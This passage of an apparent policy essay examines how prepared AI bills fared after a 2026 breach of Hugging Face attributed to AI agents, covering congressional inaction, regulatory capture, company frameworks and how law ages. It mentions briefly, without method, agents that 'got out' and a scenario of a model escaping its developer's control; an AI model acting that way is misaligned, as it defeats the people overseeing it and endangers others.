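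The Kill Switch text has an appeals procedure, which most of the international designs lack, and it sets out details that few people would want to negotiate while a model was out of control. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Department of Homeland Security to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. The department would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

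### The bills written afterwards

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 3 September. The bill would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology a year to write security standards for organisations that use AI agents, including a requirement for logs that nobody can alter. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, although companies bidding for federal contracts would face pressure to meet them (Sabin, 2026, *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*). The standards might help a company in Hugging Face's position see which agents are on its network, but they seem to require much less of the company whose agents got out.

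In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz started late and were still working on an unpublished bill. It builds on one that Thune and Klobuchar got through committee in the previous Congress, aides told Roll Call (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

The strictest proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, was new. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). By November, Casar was prioritizing a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

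People who draft laws in quiet times risk asking for too little, and the FRONTIER Act may be an example. Trahan herself said in September that it should "just be the start". But Congress did not pass even this fairly modest bill, so there is no sign yet that its sponsors lost anything by asking for less.

### Attention without a vote

Solender wrote in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) that the September warnings had "breathed new life into existing bipartisan proposals". Lieu promoted the Kill Switch Act again. Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on their bill, saying that recent incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about what AI agents could do. On 16 September, ten House members from both parties, including Trahan, Obernolte and Lieu, told House leaders that the incidents were "warning shots" and asked for immediate action. Their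 letter, quoted in *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), mentions dozens of bipartisan bills that committees had already approved, so a lack of drafted legislation was clearly not the obstacle.

The people who controlled the schedule saw less need to act. House Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. He also signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that lasted past the election. President Trump called the danger a "hoax" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Thune wondered whether the Senate bill would gain any support. Roll Call found that no bill had a critical mass of support. A September copy of LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the FRONTIER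 Act after its introduction and referral to committee.

This is close to what Romer and Rosenthal's model would predict, because the power lay with whoever decided what came to a vote. It also qualifies Sherman's point about relationships. Obernolte and Trahan are insiders, and both sit on the main committee that received their bill. They could get it introduced quickly but could not get it to the floor.

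A lack of public support does not seem to have been the problem either. Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring companies to be able to shut their systems down. But polls like this measure agreement more than urgency, and the Speaker could let the question wait without much risk.

The number of rival bills may have made it harder to pass any of them. Members who wanted to act could support testing by the Energy Department, audits overseen by the Commerce Department, shutdown orders from Homeland Security or voluntary standards. Competition between drafts should stop any one author from dictating the result, but it can also split supporters. It is hard to tell how much this mattered in 2026, because Johnson might have refused to hold a vote even on a single agreed bill.

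The only relevant law enacted that summer was Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July. It will be the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Legislators had passed it by early June, so the Hugging Face incident could not have influenced their votes.

### What governments did instead

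Congress could investigate without passing legislation. Hawley sent OpenAI sixteen questions about the attack, with answers due by 1 October, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

Trump's position shifted somewhat during the autumn. On 4 October he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). A president can set up a task force much faster than Congress can create an agency, but can end it just as fast. *Congress moves at tech pace* gives the example of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Biden administration created in 2022 under an executive order. The board's investigation of a break-in at Microsoft was respected, but the Trump administration dissolved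 the board by memo in January 2025, while the board was investigating another attack.

The administration argued against new rules abroad. In early September, American officials urged the G20 countries to regulate AI lightly. Later that month, some House Democrats circulated a letter asking Trump to lead an international effort on AI rules (Gold, *House Democrat pushes global effort on AI rules*, 2026). On 19 November, Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

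On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a declaration called the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

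The Paris Call could still be a useful first step, as the voluntary guidelines on nuclear accidents were before Chernobyl, if the signatories work out what an alert should contain and then send some. But the two countries with the most advanced AI are absent, which is a serious weakness because both superpowers belonged to the agency that issued the nuclear guidelines.

Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports that on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. The Council of Europe spent about twice as long on its AI convention, and it had fewer countries and no rival superpowers to reconcile. Such a short deadline favours people who already have a draft. But the most complete draft, MIRI's, depends on an agreement between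 the United States and China, and neither government has offered to lead.

### Was the incident too small?

Supporters of advance drafting can reasonably say that the events of July 2026 were not the kind of crisis they had in mind. Hugging Face said the intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, and it found no sign that they had altered its public models. Nobody died, and the harm was far smaller than in the 2008 financial crisis or the poisonings that led to the 1938 drug law.

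This defence can become circular, because people can call any incident too small once it has failed to produce a law. A threshold set beforehand is a fairer measure. The Kill Switch text sets one for harmful conduct by a model at 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, and the June draft defined a catastrophe as more than 50 casualties or $1 billion. The known harm at Hugging Face was far below both thresholds, so the incident was a warning by the standards of the legislators most worried about AI.

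The episode was still a focusing event. Solender credits the September warnings with reviving the bills, even though the warnings involved no new damage. Proposals can evidently get attention without casualties, though casualties may be needed to get a vote in Congress.

Another explanation is that the incident did not convince decision-makers that existing law was inadequate. Trump said the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. The June export controls were some evidence for this, since they had taken a model off the market without any new law. Lieu saw the same episode as proof that the existing tools were too blunt. A leader who agrees with Trump has little reason to accept a new bill, however well drafted, until existing powers publicly fail.

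It is also early to judge the outcome. By early December, less than five months had passed since OpenAI's disclosure, and the House had been in recess for six weeks of that time. Congress took longer than that to pass each of two earlier laws, the 1938 drug law and the law on reporting cyberattacks. The record so far suggests that texts drafted in advance helped members respond within days, but that a quick response was not enough to get a vote.

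### The next Congress

The midterm elections changed who will set the schedule in Congress. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) say Democrats will hold both chambers from January and think this could bring a federal AI standard. They also say AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign, so the new majority has no clear mandate on it.

If the new leaders pass a bill without another serious incident, that would suggest that control of the agenda mattered more than the size of the shock. Failure would be harder to interpret, because most bills still need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump can veto whatever passes.

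Democrats would not necessarily choose the FRONTIER Act. The House Democratic Commission on AI, which Lieu co-chairs, opposed the June draft within hours of its release. Safety groups objected to its limits on state laws. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation called those limits a "generational mistake." The same group supports the Kill Switch Act. Lieu has privately proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI, which would give supporters another place to advance a bill.

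Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs and could fix them when they do. Lieu and Moran could add a sentence saying that the testing exemption ends when a model leaves the test environment. Obernolte and Trahan could restore the whistleblower protections and the funding from a text they have already written.

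## Whose interests can a prepared draft serve?

A prepared draft can serve its authors at the expense of the people the law should protect. This is a form of *capture*, the shaping of a rule or institution to serve a narrow interest, often that of regulated companies or people in power. Preparing drafts could make capture easier in three ways. Perhaps only rich or powerful groups can keep a draft ready. A legislature in a hurry may miss clauses that benefit the author. A weak law may also satisfy the public and end the pressure for a stronger one, though the evidence for this is not as good as for the first two.

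### Who can keep a draft ready?

Myanmar's generals controlled the drafting of the 2008 constitution from the beginning. Aung San Suu Kyi's party, the National League for Democracy, had won about four-fifths of the seats in the 1990 election, but the military refused to give up power until there was a new constitution. It opened a convention in 1993, chose most of the delegates and told them to give the armed forces a leading role in politics. The League left in 1995. A 1996 law set prison terms of up to 20 years for criticising the convention or drafting another constitution without permission.

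In February 2008 the generals announced a referendum for May. Cyclone Nargis struck on 2 May and left about 138,000 people dead or missing. The government still held the vote on 10 May in most of the country, delayed it by only two weeks in the worst-hit areas, and reported 92% approval.

Myanmar's constitution lets the commander-in-chief appoint a quarter of parliament, and major amendments need more than three-quarters of the votes, so the military can block them by itself. Lawyers use the term *entrenchment* for making a rule harder to change than ordinary law. Military members of parliament blocked amendments in 2020, and the army cited the constitution's emergency clauses when it seized power in 2021.

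Myanmar's generals had already scheduled the constitutional referendum when the cyclone struck, so the cyclone did not create their opportunity, though it must have made campaigning against them harder. The case is more useful as evidence about preparation, because the generals had 15 years after the convention opened to work on the draft constitution, and they used that time to protect the military.

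In a democracy nobody can outlaw rival drafts, but some groups can afford to write many more than others. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) brings together companies and mostly conservative state legislators to write model bills, which the legislators can introduce under their own names. *Copy, Paste, Legislate* (2019), an investigation by USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity, compared nearly a million bills with model texts from many groups. It found that over eight years legislators introduced at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from models, and that more than 2,100 became law. ALEC's models accounted for nearly 2,900 of these bills and more than 600 of the laws.

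About 21% of the bills copied from ALEC passed, the same rate as for all copied bills. ALEC's advantage therefore seems to have been the number of bills it got introduced, rather than a better chance of passing each one. We can't tell from these counts how many of the laws would have passed anyway with different wording.

Alexander Hertel-Fernandez (2014), in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, found that the legislators who used ALEC's texts tended to be conservative and to have less experience and less staff. Ready-made bills are most useful to legislators who have nobody to write their own. AI legislation is likely to have the same problem, since few legislative offices employ anyone who could draft a testing requirement for an advanced model.

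### What gets through in a hurry?

Sherman counts the USA PATRIOT Act, the surveillance law passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, among the successes of preparation. The Bush administration presented its bill eight days after the attacks, and Congress passed the final version about five weeks later, according to the ACLU's *Wiretapping Provisions of Anti-Terrorism Legislation* (2001).

Some of the USA PATRIOT Act's contents had been proposed years earlier. In *The Uniting and Strengthening America Act of 2001*, a Senate speech on the bill that became the Act, Leahy (2001) described a 1995 amendment that would have allowed emergency wiretaps in terrorism cases and defined domestic terrorism. The Senate set it aside, mostly on party lines. John Ashcroft, then a senator, voted against it, and Orrin Hatch said, "I do not think we should expand the wiretap laws any further." In 2001 Ashcroft,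 as attorney general, asked for wider powers, and Hatch sponsored the new bill, which contained a very similar definition of domestic terrorism.

Leahy, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee and complained about the rush, also had older proposals to add. The new bill included large parts of his earlier bill for crime victims, which would release more than $700 million that a spending cap had held back. The new bill also tripled the number of border staff in states along the Canadian border, including his own state, Vermont. Few people would call money for crime victims capture, but almost everyone with an unfinished project had a reason to attach it to a bill that was certain to pass.

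The bill did not get the usual scrutiny. Senate leaders kept it out of committee, where members would normally have amended it. Ashcroft spent an hour and three-quarters at the committee's hearing, and two weeks later he still had not answered members' written questions. Even so, negotiators removed some of the worst parts. The administration had listed more than 40 crimes as terrorism whatever the circumstances. Leahy pointed out that a teenager who damaged NASA's website by flooding it with messages could have faced life in prison. The final list was shorter, and the penalties were more moderate.

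The House Judiciary Committee had approved a more restrained alternative by 36 votes to none, but House leaders replaced it with a text closer to the Senate's, which the House then passed. Romer and Rosenthal described this power over the agenda, which means a good rival draft helps little if leaders keep it from a vote.

An emergency can also lead officials to adopt only the parts of an earlier plan that suit them. In 2000, a White House group from 15 agencies proposed changes to wiretap law. The group's chairman recalls in Brookings' *Administration wiretap proposal hits the right issues but goes too far* that police found new technology harder to monitor, while others complained that the law protected e-mails less than phone calls. Courts had to exclude illegally wiretapped calls from evidence, but not illegally intercepted e-mails. The PATRIOT Act gave the police much of what they wanted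 and did not extend the exclusion rule to e-mails.

The Act also went further than its supporters had described. According to Brookings (2016), Congress meant to help investigate specific, named suspects, but the government later relied on the law to collect Americans' communication records in bulk. More time in 2001 might not have prevented this, because the collection depended on a secret interpretation of the law.

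Roberta Romano's case against crisis legislation began with another American law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002 after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), Romano argued that the act's corporate governance rules were old reform ideas that existing research did not support. One rule barred accounting firms from selling most consulting services to companies they audited. Of the 25 studies she counted on whether such services made audits worse, 19 found no harm.

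Robert Prentice and David Spence replied in *Sarbanes-Oxley as Quack Corporate Governance* (2007) that Romano had read the research too selectively and that Congress had deliberated more than she acknowledged. Studies of ordinary audits may also reveal little about the rare, very large frauds that Congress was trying to prevent. John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 later studies in *SOX after Ten Years* (2014). They found that financial reporting had probably improved and that the initial costs had fallen, but they could not say whether the benefits exceeded the costs.

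John Coffee made a more basic objection in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), arguing that reforms to protect investors usually lose in quiet times because companies are organised and investors are not. On this view, a crisis is one of the few moments when capture is weak. Sarbanes-Oxley fits fairly well, because accountants had defeated most of the limits on consulting that the financial regulator proposed two years earlier.

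Romano and Coffee could both be right, because a crisis weakens whoever was blocking a proposal, whether an industry protecting its income or civil libertarians protecting privacy. The risk of passing a harmful clause is greatest when the opponents whom crises usually weaken are the ones who would have found it.

### Can a weak law prevent a stronger one?

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest AI bills in American states failed, while modest ones that resembled companies' existing practice became law. This fits the worry that weak laws use up the chance to pass stronger ones, but the same pattern would also appear if the strict bills never had enough votes.

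Experiments test the idea more directly. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz asked voters, activists and government officials about environmental rules. All three groups became less interested in strict government regulation when companies had adopted modest voluntary limits, especially if every company in the industry had joined. In *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019), David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein found that support for a carbon tax fell when people could also choose a mild measure that signed households up for green electricity by default. Telling people how little the mild measure would achieve helped restore support for the tax.

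These experiments measured opinions, mostly in calm conditions, and a legislature may behave differently after a disaster. American state laws on AI have instead become stricter so far. California began with fairly light duties, and New York and Illinois then passed stronger laws. California's law left other states free to do this, but a weak federal law that overrode state laws would stop them, so the override is probably the clause to read most carefully in any federal draft.

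### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June 2026 and gave public-spirited reasons for it. The blueprint calls for decisions by "democratic governments—not private companies acting alone" and for reducing risk "without locking today's industry structure into law". Large developers would need an independent audit every year and would get no blanket protection from lawsuits over severe harm.

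Companies would also have to submit the most capable models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing office, for evaluation before releasing them. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. If it missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. OpenAI justifies this by arguing that several sources of expertise are better than a single gatekeeper, and that companies benefit from releasing models step by step. Congress would override state laws on the same risks to give companies one set of rules.

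In a markup for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, Khan concludes that the blueprint specifies its override of state laws far more fully than the measurement methods, risk thresholds and assessors on which everything else depends. This is true of how ready each part is, though not of its length, since the override gets a couple of sentences and CAISI gets about two pages. Congress can cancel state laws in one sentence, but nobody has an agreed way to measure how far AI is speeding up its own development, and few outside auditors are qualified to examine an advanced model.

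The timing of the override therefore matters, because OpenAI proposes it for when the federal framework is "in place", which could mean the day Congress passes the law or the day CAISI can actually test models. If the testing took three years to set up, the first reading would leave companies without working state or federal rules for those three years. A short clause could prevent this by keeping state laws in force until CAISI had completed its first evaluations.

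Khan is also concerned about who would write the tests. CAISI would develop its methods with the companies and rely partly on their measurements, so the industry could influence what counts as dangerous without any change to the law. Khan accepts that the companies have expertise the government needs, but wants published methods, independent checks and a public body with the final say. The blueprint also recommends hiring people from AI companies but doesn't mention rules on conflicts of interest. Khan suggests that because there are only about five leading developers, government staff could do the assessments themselves, which might be quicker than building a private auditing industry.

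These gaps could all benefit OpenAI, but that does not prove it planned them. The company describes its recommendations as guiding principles and says that CAISI should get new duties only if it also gets the staff and money to carry them out. Legislators can fix the gaps without settling what OpenAI intended.

### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic published its own proposal eight days after OpenAI's. Amodei, its chief executive, explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* why the company had previously asked for little more than transparency. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, and a law written too early could have imposed pointless duties while missing the real dangers. He said the company had seen this with its own voluntary rules, where requirements that mattered very little could take up 95% of the effort. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear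 enough for binding rules like those for aircraft.

Anthropic's (2026) framework covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. It lists several ways government could block or deter dangerous releases, including court orders and bans on further releases until a company corrects a violation. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that the ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of wanting to lock in its dominance.

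David Sacks, an investor and formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, claims that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win rules that only it can easily follow (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Anthropic's Dario Amodei replied that the company tries "very hard" to write proposals that slow down the leading developers and give smaller competitors an advantage.

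The thresholds support Amodei's reply, because a small start-up would have no new duties. But they do not help a company that is just becoming a serious rival. Suppose complying costs every covered company $20 million a year. That is 4% of revenue for a company that has just reached $500 million, but about 0.03% for Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August, according to Kahn. Anthropic also proposes fines that rise with revenue, but these would correct the imbalance only for companies that break the rules.

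Anthropic's draft is more cautious than OpenAI's about overriding state law. Under Anthropic's draft, Congress should do so only after passing rules at least as strong as the draft's strongest measures, and only for the specific functions that Congress takes over. This protects the states, but it also makes one company's document the standard for judging a federal law. The standard is low in one respect, since the draft gives companies 15 days to report a serious incident while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours.

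Amodei also promised "substantial financial backing" for the company's proposals. In the same essay, he warns that companies can grow powerful enough to capture the state. Both statements can be sincere, but a legislator reading the draft should remember the promised financial backing.

Comparing the two companies' texts is useful because they disagree. Someone who reads only OpenAI's might not notice that an evaluator could have the power to stop a release. But the comparison reveals much less about interests the companies share, so other authors have to find the problems those interests create. For example, both companies ask for legal protection when competitors exchange safety information, and Khan warns that companies could use these exchanges to coordinate their releases.

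### Drafts from advocates and governments

Advocacy groups have reputations, donors and beliefs to protect, even though they do not sell AI models. A group that tests models could also gain work from a law that makes companies hire outside testers. Sherman wants advocates to circulate their proposals and their own definition of the problem before a crisis. This plan is reasonable if they are right about the danger, but it would work equally well if they are wrong, and it relies on the same shortage of time and staff that helps ALEC.

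Governments also write drafts that increase their own power, as Ashcroft's draft did. An emergency power over AI could let an administration punish a company it dislikes while sparing one it favours. Anthropic's framework would require the agency to treat equally capable models alike and would let companies quickly challenge the agency's orders in court. Those clauses would protect Anthropic, but also its competitors and the public.

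A simple way to compare authors is to ask what each would gain from its draft and what it would have to pay.

| Draft | What could serve the author | What would cost the author |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | State safety laws lose their force | Yearly audits and tests before release |
| Anthropic's framework | Fixed costs are hardest on newer rivals | Government could block its models |
| MIRI's draft agreement | The world adopts a halt that MIRI already wanted | Very little |
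| Ashcroft's bill, 2001 | Wider powers for Ashcroft's own department | Very little |

MIRI's researchers could be right that the world needs a halt, but they would not lose a business or a job if the limits were ten times too strict, so they have less reason than a company to notice the mistake. Companies have the opposite bias, so it makes sense to have each side check the other's estimates of cost and danger.

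### Which safeguards have worked?

The easiest safeguard is to publish the draft early. When the Treasury's bank rescue proposal became public in 2008, the uproar over its ban on court review led Congress to add oversight within two weeks. Publication had a more limited effect on ALEC. In 2011 the Center for Media and Democracy, a watchdog group, published more than 800 of ALEC's model bills. Bad publicity the next year drove away several large companies and led ALEC to close the committee that had promoted gun and voting laws, but legislators kept copying its other models. Publication seems to work when a clause is easy to understand and enough people are paying attention, which is unlikely for the technical annex of an AI bill.

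Rival drafts have a better record when someone can get them a vote. Senator McMahon's bill defeated the War Department's plan for atomic energy in 1946, and Leahy's competing proposals gave negotiators something to trade against Ashcroft's in 2001. The House committee's unanimous bill failed that year because House leaders replaced it. A legislature could adopt a rule in advance that guarantees at least one vote on an alternative to any emergency AI bill. The rule would need to be hard to waive, since leaders in a hurry would try to do so.

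Inviting excluded groups helps only if they can change the result. Myanmar's convention had hundreds of delegates, but the generals had already settled the main point. Open consultation also tends to favour those who can afford to respond. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason and Susan Webb Yackee examined comments on 40 American federal rules. Businesses had sent more than half of the comments, and agencies changed the rules more often in the direction businesses wanted. Funding technical advisers for consumer groups, unions and small developers might reduce the imbalance, though there is little evidence yet on how well this would work for AI.

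The best experimental evidence concerns conflicts of interest among auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports a two-year trial with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and auditors often reported illegal emissions as just within the limit. In the trial, some factories instead had auditors assigned to them at random. These auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that others might repeat their measurements. They were about 80% less likely to report a false pass, and the factories cut their pollution.

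Anthropic suggests random assignment and pooled funding as options for AI evaluators, and the Gujarat result is a good reason to make both compulsory. But the trial combined several changes, so it is unclear which mattered most. Checking an AI evaluation is also harder than repeating a smoke measurement, because experts may disagree in good faith about whether a model is dangerous.

Disclosing who wrote a draft is a poor substitute for checking it independently. In an experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), advisers who had to reveal a conflict of interest gave more biased advice, and the people they advised did not discount it enough. A note on a bill's cover naming the company that wrote it would be useful, but legislators would still need someone independent to check the clauses.

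Later review has a mixed record. According to Herman's *The USA PATRIOT Act and the Submajoritarian Fourth Amendment*, Congress put four-year sunset clauses on sixteen of the act's more controversial provisions. During 2005 Congress seemed willing to renew all of them with few changes. It postponed the deadline to 10 March 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USA PATRIOT Act Sunset*, and renewed the law on 9 March. *The Patriot Act and the Surveillance Society* describes the renewal debate as taking place in "virtually complete darkness" because the administration released almost none of the details needed to judge the powers.

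The sunsets became more useful once people knew what the government was doing. The renewal law required the Justice Department's inspector general to audit some of the powers, and in 2007 those audits found that the FBI had misused its authority to demand records without a judge's approval. Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 exposed the bulk collection of phone records. *National security civil liberties can we have both* explains that Congress effectively abolished that programme in 2015, when another sunset was forcing it to act anyway.

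Congress can also correct a crisis law that has no expiry date. It exempted small companies from Sarbanes-Oxley's most expensive auditing rule in 2010 and gave many newly listed ones a temporary exemption in 2012, though Romano had argued that such laws are very hard to revise. Coffee would see a danger in this, because a review held years after the crisis gives industry a chance to weaken the law when the public is paying little attention. An AI law with a sunset clause should therefore require an independent audit well before the deadline and the publication of as much of it as possible. It would also be sensible to make the basic duty to report accidents permanent, so that companies cannot end it by delaying the renewal.

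## What if the draft does not fit the crisis that comes?

A prepared draft can fail because its drafters expected a different kind of emergency, because its technical terms have gone out of date, or because nobody can correct it once it is law. Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. For example, precise numbers help officials act on the first day, but they go out of date faster than the rest of the text.

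### Planning for the wrong emergency

In 2019 many people believed that Britain was one of the countries best prepared for a pandemic. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Report*, published in July 2024, called this belief "dangerously mistaken" and concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic." The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and concerned influenza. The government assumed that nobody could stop a new influenza virus from spreading, so it planned mainly to treat the sick and limit disruption. When the coronavirus arrived, Britain had no system of testing, tracing and isolation that it could expand quickly.

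The British government had never properly tested its pandemic strategy. In 2020 ministers neither applied nor adapted it, and they later abandoned it, so their failures did not come from following a bad plan. The plan probably did more harm before the pandemic, by making people think the country was prepared. Britain could have built a large contact-tracing service, which would have been useful against several diseases, without correctly guessing which disease would come next.

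AI crises could vary at least as much. Wilkinson and colleagues sort them into malicious use, malfunction, and systemic failures that arise because society depends on AI. The table gives a rough judgement of how some common powers would perform in one example of each.

| Power in the draft | Terrorists use a model to design a pathogen | A model escapes its developer's control | Several AI providers fail at once |
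|---|---|---|---|
| Demand records from companies | Useful | Useful | Useful |
| Require incident reports | Useful | Useful | Useful |
| Suspend a model | Useful if no copies are circulating | Useful if officials can find the copies | Could make the outage worse |
| License large training runs | Too late | Too late for this model | Little use |
| Require backup suppliers | Little use | Some use, since customers could switch | Useful |

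The powers to get information are useful in every column, so it makes sense to finish those clauses first. Licensing, which many advocates care about most, would mainly help prevent a later crisis. That may still be a good reason to adopt it, but its supporters should expect the objection that it would not have stopped the accident that just happened.

### Terms that go out of date

Germany's 1871 constitution devoted 11 of its 78 articles to railways and the telegraph (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, 2007). That level of detail looks odd now, and the details in AI laws will look odd much sooner because AI is getting cheaper so quickly. Roodman and Bye's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a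 year. Roodman's full report, *The plunging price of thought* (2026), gives this as about 47% a quarter since 2023.

At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 at the time of drafting would cost about $77 a year later ($1,000 ÷ 13) and about $6 after two years ($1,000 ÷ 13²).

Suppose the task is an attempt to break into a bank's computers, and the drafters require checks only on customers who spend more than $100,000 a month on AI. When they write the rule, a criminal can make 100 attempts a month without reaching the limit. Two years later, the same money buys nearly 17,000 attempts, so although the limit is still in force, the expense no longer stops anyone from trying to break in.

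The exact rate is uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate, a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year, and Roodman and Bye found that the rate differed between kinds of test.

| Yearly fall in cost | $1,000 task after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold, the low end in *The Price of Progress* | $200 | $40 |
| 7-fold, the slowest of the games | $143 | $20 |
| 13-fold, the overall figure | $77 | $6 |
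| 19-fold, the fastest of the mathematics tests | $53 | $3 |

Test scores are also an imperfect proxy for real work, where people have to check results and repeat failed attempts. But even if the cost of real work fell only 3-fold a year, the $1,000 task would cost $111 after two years, and the rule would still be likely to fail.

Costs fall at a particularly bad time for laws made after a crisis. Roodman and Bye found that they fall fastest just after AI first reaches a given level of ability, by 66% a quarter, and that the decline slows to 32% a quarter two years later. If a new ability causes the crisis, legislators will be writing their rule while the price of that ability is falling fastest.

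*The Price of Progress* finds that the newest models are becoming more expensive to run. A spending limit may therefore continue to cover the leading companies and their biggest customers but miss everyone who cheaply reproduces last year's advances. That gap is tolerable if only the most capable models are dangerous, but not if the worry is a particular ability, such as designing a pathogen, that stays dangerous after it becomes cheap.

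Lowering the limit automatically wouldn't work for long. If the $100,000 limit fell 13-fold every year, it would be $3.50 after four years and would cover almost everybody. A regulator could use its judgement to reset the figure, which is why Winter and Bullock want agencies to define which models a law covers. They also point to a problem with the European Union's AI Act that changing the numbers wouldn't solve. Officials can update many of its technical annexes, but the Act attaches important duties to models rather than to the companies that make them. When somebody modifies a model, it is often unclear whether the result is a new model with its own duties.

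### Laws that nobody can correct

The best statistics on whether a founding text can survive change come from constitutions. Elkins and colleagues recorded the constitutions of nearly every independent state from 1789 to 2006 and found 792 new constitutional systems, of which 192 were still in force. They then estimated how a constitution's yearly risk of being replaced or suspended varied with its design, after accounting for wars, coups, wealth, ethnic divisions and other factors.

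The average constitution lasted 17 years, and only 19% lasted at least 50. Several features of a constitution's text and of how the country adopted it were associated with lasting longer.

| Feature | How they measured it | Association with survival |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of amendment | Predicted from the formal procedure | 70% of easily amended texts reach age 50, against 13% of hard-to-amend ones |
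| Courts can interpret the constitution | Whether the text gives a court this power | Yearly risk about 43% lower |
| Inclusion at approval | Referendum or elected convention | Longer life in democracies, but not in autocracies |
| Inclusion in drafting | Whether the country was becoming more democratic, as a rough substitute | Risk about 4% lower for each point on a democracy scale |
| Detail | Number of words | Longer texts last slightly longer |

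"Easily amended" and "hard to amend" here mean one standard deviation above and below the average ease of amendment. The results on inclusion are weaker, partly because nobody had a good historical measure of who took part in drafting.

The finding on detail surprised Elkins and colleagues, who had expected short texts to adapt better. *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, a later book by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, counts detail as a strength, along with flexibility and inclusion. Detail may help because groups that have bargained over a long text know what they would lose if it were discarded.

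Their explanation for the large effect of amendment starts with a leader whose plans are blocked by the constitution. In 1937 Brazil's president, Getúlio Vargas, could not legally stand for re-election the next year, so he cancelled the 1934 constitution and wrote another. In the 1990s and early 2000s, presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia faced similar limits and got them amended, and their constitutions survived. These examples make flexibility look less attractive than the percentages do, because the constitutions survived through amendments that gave presidents what they wanted. An AI agency could also last for decades by never opposing anyone powerful.

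Ginsburg and Melton returned to the subject in 2015 and found that formal amendment procedures did not reliably predict how often countries amended their constitutions. A country's political habits seemed to matter more. If so, those habits may explain some of the gap between 70% and 13%, and no drafter can write them into a text. The United States has kept its constitution since 1789, even though it is very hard to amend.

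Amending an ordinary AI law requires no special majority, but it can still be hard in practice. Winter and Bullock note that only 27 bills passed by Congress in 2023 became law. Relying on Congress to correct a draft's mistakes is therefore a large risk. Letting the agency change technical details is faster, but it also lets a captured agency weaken them with few people watching.

### Texts built in modules

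Wilkinson and colleagues set three conditions for an "off-the-shelf" agreement to work after a crisis. First, states must agree on its core, which includes its scope, main obligations and language, and a general approach to managing compliance. Second, the rest should come in modules that governments can match to the emergency, and they should be able to adjust the agreement after it takes effect. Third, those who carry it out must be ready to use existing enforcement bodies.

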